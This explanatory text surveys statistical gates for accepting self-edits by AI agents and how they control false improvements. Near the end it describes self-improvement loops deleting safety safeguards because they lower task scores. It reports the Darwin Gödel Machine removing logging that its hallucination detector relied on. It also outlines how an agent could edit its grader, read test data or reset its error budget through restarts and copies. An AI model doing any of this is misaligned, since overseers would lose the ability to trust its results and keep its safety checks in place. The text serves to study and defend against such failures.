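ZayxShawn tested the rule on agents built from small language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. In each round, another model suggested one edit to the agent's prompt, and the agent tried it on 40 school mathematics problems. ZayxShawn then checked every accepted edit on 120 separate problems not used in the decision. When no large improvement was available, the greedy agents accepted 13 to 21 edits per run on average, and 72% to 100% of these failed to raise accuracy on the separate problems. The smallest model ended 4.9 points less accurate than it began, while the largest had no net loss. Each model had only three runs, so the number of useless edits is better established than the loss of accuracy they caused.

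### Evidence as betting wealth

PACE, ZayxShawn's alternative to greedy acceptance, measures evidence with an e-value. An e-value is the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets on the changed version, one item at a time. If the change doesn't help, the bets are fair at best, so a large increase in wealth is evidence that the change helps.

The test works as follows:

1. Run both versions on the same item. Skip it if both are right or both are wrong.
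2. Otherwise, bet a fraction λ of the current wealth E on the changed version. Set w = 1 if only the changed version is right and w = 0 if only the incumbent is, then multiply E by 1 + λ(2w − 1).
3. Accept the change as soon as E reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted error rate. If the items run out first, keep the incumbent.

PACE uses λ = 0.5 and α = 5%. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, a loss halves it, and the change passes when the wealth reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5^8 is about 25.6. With one loss, the change needs ten wins.

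To see why this limits false passes, let p be the chance that a useless change wins the next bet. Since p is at most 1/2 whatever happened before, the wealth is multiplied on average by

1 + λ(2p − 1) ≤ 1.

The average wealth therefore never rises above 1, even for a gambler who stops on reaching 1/α. Let P be the probability of ever reaching that level. Gamblers who reach it have at least 1/α, and the rest have at least zero, so the average wealth is at least P/α. It follows that P/α ≤ 1, and so

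P ≤ α.

Ville's inequality lets the agent check the total after every item and stop early, which would raise the error rate of an ordinary significance test. The true error rate can be well below the limit. For example, if the two versions differ on 16 items, PACE accepts a useless change 1.8% of the time.

In a second experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so that removing it would bring a large, known improvement. With the largest model, PACE raised accuracy by 74 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points between runs. Greedy acceptance raised it by 54 points, with a standard deviation of 30, because it sometimes also accepted harmful edits. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items did as well as PACE, so PACE's advantage over greedy acceptance came from demanding stronger evidence rather than from using e-values. Demanding stronger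 evidence also means rejecting some real improvements. When ZayxShawn planted a milder flaw in a smaller model's prompt, PACE gained 14 points and greedy acceptance gained 18.

The proof also assumes that earlier results on the test items did not influence the proposal. PACE reuses the same 40 items, and ZayxShawn's only evidence that this is harmless comes from experiments.

### Three different guarantees

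With a 5% limit on false acceptances for each modification, an agent that tries 100 useless changes can still accept five of them on average. By the earlier formula for independent attempts, it is almost certain to accept at least one. Other gates limit errors over the whole run.

The Statistical Gödel Machine, proposed in 2025 and revised in 2026, is named after an older idea for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Most AI systems cannot produce such proofs, so the Statistical Gödel Machine uses statistical tests instead, with an error budget that covers the whole run.

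TRUST instead limits the share of accepted changes that are bad. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, set this limit at 30% in their main experiments and counted a change as bad if it lost at least 10 points.

| Gate | What it limits | Limit | What it allows over 100 useless proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | Chance of accepting each useless change | 5% | Up to five acceptances on average |
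| Statistical Gödel Machine | Chance of any false acceptance in the run | 5% | At most a 5% chance of one or more |
| TRUST | Expected share of accepted changes that lose 10 points or more | 30% | Any number, if each loses less than 10 points |

If all 100 proposals would lose 10 points or more, TRUST has at most a 30% chance of accepting any of them, because a single acceptance would make 100% of the accepted changes bad. But its guarantee doesn't cover changes that lose 9 points each. A series of them could cause the kind of deterioration that Feng, Emerson and Simon studied, so a system that uses TRUST should also compare each new version with the original.

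### A budget for the whole run

Under a whole-run budget, later changes need much stronger evidence. With PACE's bets and the schedule that gives attempt k a share of 1/[k(k + 1)], a 5% budget has these effects:

| Attempt | Wealth needed | Wins needed if there are no losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 |
| 10 | 2,200 | 19 |
| 100 | 202,000 | 31 |

A 40-item test could hardly ever justify a change by the hundredth attempt. The revised version of the Gödel Machine includes a proof that this problem is general. If the strength of the evidence from any one test has a fixed limit, a system with a limited lifetime budget will make only a finite number of changes, however long it runs. Using longer tests for later attempts can avoid this.

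The Statistical Gödel Machine paper simulated 2,000 runs on a small problem where the value of every configuration was known. When the system adopted changes after only a short screening test, 76.5% of runs included at least one false acceptance, and all of those runs adopted a change that did real harm. When the system also had to confirm each change on fresh evidence under an error budget, it made no false acceptances, which puts the true rate below about 0.2% of runs. Confirmation raised final performance from 75.8% to 77.7% but needed about nine times as many comparisons.

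This result is mostly due to the confirmation test. A version that confirmed each change but had no whole-run budget also had no false acceptances, and it performed just as well with slightly fewer comparisons. In an easier variant of the problem, even screening alone made no mistakes.

In a set of artificial tasks with 40 rounds per run, the budget itself cut the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3.4–4.0% to 0.2% or less. But almost all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect, and the stricter test also rejected useful changes. In one of the four settings, the system accepted 5.0 useful changes per run with the budget and 5.4 without it. In all four, the system with the budget used more testing and finished with lower performance than the one without it.

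A whole-run budget is therefore worth its drawbacks mainly when a single bad change would be dangerous or hard to reverse. An agent that rewords its prompt can usually fix a mistake in a later round, so a limit on each change may be enough.

### Limiting the share of bad changes

TRUST becomes more lenient as it accepts more changes. If it has accepted R changes so far and now accepts a bad one, it will end with at least R + 1 accepted changes, so the bad one adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the final share of accepted changes that are bad. If the test has an error rate of α, the expected addition is at most α/(R + 1). TRUST deducts that amount from its budget before the test, and its total deductions never exceed the budget, so the expected bad share can't exceed the budget either.

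For example, a 30% error budget divided evenly over 30 rounds allows 1% per round. Before any acceptance, the error rate for each test is 1%, and a change needs a betting wealth of 100 to be accepted. After four acceptances, the same 1% allows an error rate of 5% for each test, and a wealth of 20 is enough. TRUST also has a language model read the history and assign more of the budget to promising proposals. If the model assigns the budget badly, the system may miss good changes, but the limit on bad ones still holds.

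TRUST reuses test items and corrects for this by assuming a maximum advantage that a bad change could gain from the reuse. The guarantee depends on this assumption, which is hard to check because Gao and colleagues have no method for estimating the maximum from data.

They compared TRUST with other gates on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, using two models. Each of the six combinations of benchmark and model had five runs of 30 rounds, and every run began with planted weaknesses for the agent to repair. The table shows the results averaged over the six combinations.

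| Gate | Gain in score | Accepted changes that didn't help | Helpful proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 points | 45.6% | 51% |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% | 8% |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% | 14% |
| Whole-run budget, Hoeffding test | 2.8 points | 0% | 0.6% |
| Whole-run budget, Bernstein test | 0 points | None accepted | 0% |

TRUST and PACE both prevented nearly all false acceptances. Their rates are too close to rank, since false acceptances occurred in only two of TRUST's 30 runs and one of PACE's. Greedy acceptance finished only about a point behind TRUST, despite its false acceptances, because it also accepted far more of the helpful proposals. However, its scores were less stable. Its largest drop during a run averaged 5 points, compared with less than 0.1 for TRUST.

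The two whole-run baselines together accepted only three changes in 60 runs. This is weak evidence against whole-run budgets, because the baselines used unusually demanding tests. Gao and colleagues based these baselines on the 2025 version of the Gödel Machine, with a 50% error budget divided over 30 rounds and at most 40 items per test. By the standard form of Hoeffding's inequality, a change would have to beat the incumbent by about 32 points to pass in the first round and about 52 points in the last.

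Betting would have been much less demanding at the same error rates. For items marked simply right or wrong, six wins and no losses (a lead of 15 points) would be enough in the first round, and 14 wins and no losses (a lead of 35 points) in the last. The revised Gödel Machine uses betting in its simulations and allows much longer tests, as in the image-classification experiment described earlier. Nobody has yet compared that version with TRUST.

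### Choosing and judging on different data

An agent often generates several candidate changes and proposes the one with the highest score. Confirming that change on fresh data removes selection bias, but it leaves less data for choosing. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, proposes a way to use all the data for both purposes:

1. Divide the labelled data into three parts.
2. Choose the best candidate using two parts, and compare it with the incumbent on the third. Repeat this until each part has served once as the test.
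3. Combine the three sets of test results and resample them 20,000 times to see how much the measured gain could vary by chance.
4. Accept an update only if the gain exceeds half a point in about 95% of the resamples. Then choose the final candidate using all the data.

The final candidate may differ from the three that the gate tested, so Sunaryono also checked it on data the procedure had not used. On 11 datasets new to the study, 19.1% of the updates accepted under the greedy rule failed to improve the model, compared with 1.1% of those accepted under BRIDGE.

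Small apparent gains were the main source of error. Greedy acceptance approved 459 updates with a measured gain of at most 1 point, and 164 of them were false improvements. BRIDGE approved none of the 459, but it also rejected many useful updates. Per 100 decisions, it approved 25 real improvements of more than half a point, while greedy acceptance approved about 60.

A single final test on a reserved third of the data had a similar error rate of 1.3%, but approved only 13 such improvements per 100 decisions. BRIDGE therefore improves on an ordinary second test by finding more good updates with the same amount of data.

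In 12 medical prediction tasks, none of the 1,199 updates that BRIDGE accepted was a false improvement, compared with 20% under greedy acceptance. The tasks came from only six sources, and the difference is not statistically significant when Sunaryono treats each source as one observation. Each decision began with a fresh model instead of building on an earlier update, so the results don't show how errors would accumulate in a self-improving system.

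### Safeguards that lower the score

All these gates are designed to accept changes that raise the score by more than chance. This is a problem if the score leaves out something important. For example, if removing a safety check lets an agent finish more tasks, a better statistical test will approve the removal more reliably.

So and colleagues studied this in agents that edit their own harness (the prompts, notes and rules around a fixed model). They gave each harness four written safeguards against one kind of harm. In one environment, an assistant could misuse another person's login details. In the other, an agent clearing old entries from a simulated computer service could delete entries still in use.

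The safeguards overlapped. If an agent checks that stored login details belong to the right user, deleting a separate rule against using someone else's account may cause no visible harm. In such cases, So and colleagues call the deletion *masked*. The agent still behaves safely but has lost a backup it might need if the remaining rule failed.

The researchers ran 411 improvement loops, usually eight rounds each. In 393 of them, they proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard in every round, so the results show how gates respond to deletions but not how often real agents propose them.

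With the login details, deleting a safeguard had almost no effect on the score. Greedy acceptance approved 48% of proposed deletions. Five of its six loops lost their protection, and four of those had no safeguards left. A paired significance test approved 4% of deletions and kept all six loops protected.

The result changed when safeguards made tasks harder to complete. In one version of the computer service, which limited the agent to three steps per task, the agent completed 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Across all the planted-deletion experiments, the significance test approved 9 of 292 deletions without a clear expected gain and 46 of 92 with one.

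An approximate formula for the chance that the significance test approves a deletion is

P(accept) ≈ Φ(g√n/σ − 1.645),

where g is the true average gain per task, σ is the standard deviation of the difference per task, n is the number of tasks and Φ is the normal distribution function. If g is zero, the chance is 5% for any n. If g is positive, it approaches 100% as n grows.

A larger test set makes a significance test more likely to approve deleting a safeguard that slightly lowers the agent's success rate. Suppose a check makes the agent fail 15% of the ordinary tasks it would otherwise complete, and ordinary tasks make up 90% of the test set. If deleting the check causes no new failures, the significance test approves the deletion when at least five more tasks succeed. This happens about 12% of the time with 20 tasks and about 64% of the time with 40.

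The experiments followed the same pattern. At a cost of 15%, all six loops with 20-task tests kept their protection, and all six with 40-task tests lost it. With 120-task tests, five of six loops lost it even at a cost of 3%. However, the researchers drew the 120 tasks from a pool of 60 and counted repeats separately. If each task had counted once, four of the ten approvals in the 120-task experiments would have been rejections, so the cost at which protection fails is less certain than the direction of the effect.

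Testing for harm as well as task success helps, but it can still miss the loss of backup safeguards. One gate checked each new version in 120 runs designed to provoke harm. All six loops stayed protected, but five ended with harnesses that a single deletion could make unsafe. When the researchers gave the final harnesses to a weaker model, it misused login details in 21% of runs. The weaker model relied mainly on a safeguard that the original model did not need. Two stronger models showed a much smaller effect.

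So and colleagues tried two remedies. The first forbade changes to the safety text. In the three-step computer service, protecting only the rule that told the agent to ask an owner before deleting anything kept all six loops safe, but lowered task success by 5 points. The second tested each new version with one safeguard removed at a time, and accepted it only if it stayed safe every time. This also kept every loop protected, but lowered task success in the same service by 35 points because the agent had to keep three safeguards.

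Fixed rules don't prevent every problem. So and colleagues also ran GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts, three times. It kept the rules about login details word for word in all three runs, and in two it added an instruction to log in with the stored details. The original model still followed the rules, but a weaker one misused login details in 2 of 40 runs with one harness and 5 of 40 with the other. Developers should therefore retest a self-improved harness when they move it to another model.

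### What the system must not be able to change

Statistical guarantees no longer hold if the system can alter the test. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, removed the logging that its hallucination detector relied on, according to So and colleagues. A system that can edit its evaluator can likewise raise its score by changing the grader, lowering the pass mark or excluding difficult items.

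The evaluator should run on a system that the agent can't modify. The agent can submit a proposed version and receive a decision, but it should have no access to the grading code or the pass mark. The current version's results need the same protection, because the agent could also get a new version passed by making the current one look worse.

The agent also shouldn't be able to read the confirmation data. TRUST instructs the model that proposes changes not to access the current test data, but denying the model access is stronger protection than an instruction. An agent that can open the files could train on the answers or write them into its notes.

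The count of attempts has to be outside the agent's control for the same reason. If the system can restart with a new 5% error budget, ten restarts can raise the chance of a false acceptance to about 40%, assuming the runs are independent. The count should therefore cover all versions descended from the same system, and it should not reset when the system crashes, is renamed or is copied. If an agent makes 20 copies of itself to test different changes, all 20 should share one error budget.

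An operator may still have good reason to grant a new budget, for example after collecting fresh data for a new task. Doing so accepts more risk, so the people responsible for the system should make the decision and record it in the attempt log. The old budget's guarantee covers only the attempts made under it, and the total risk includes the risk from both budgets.
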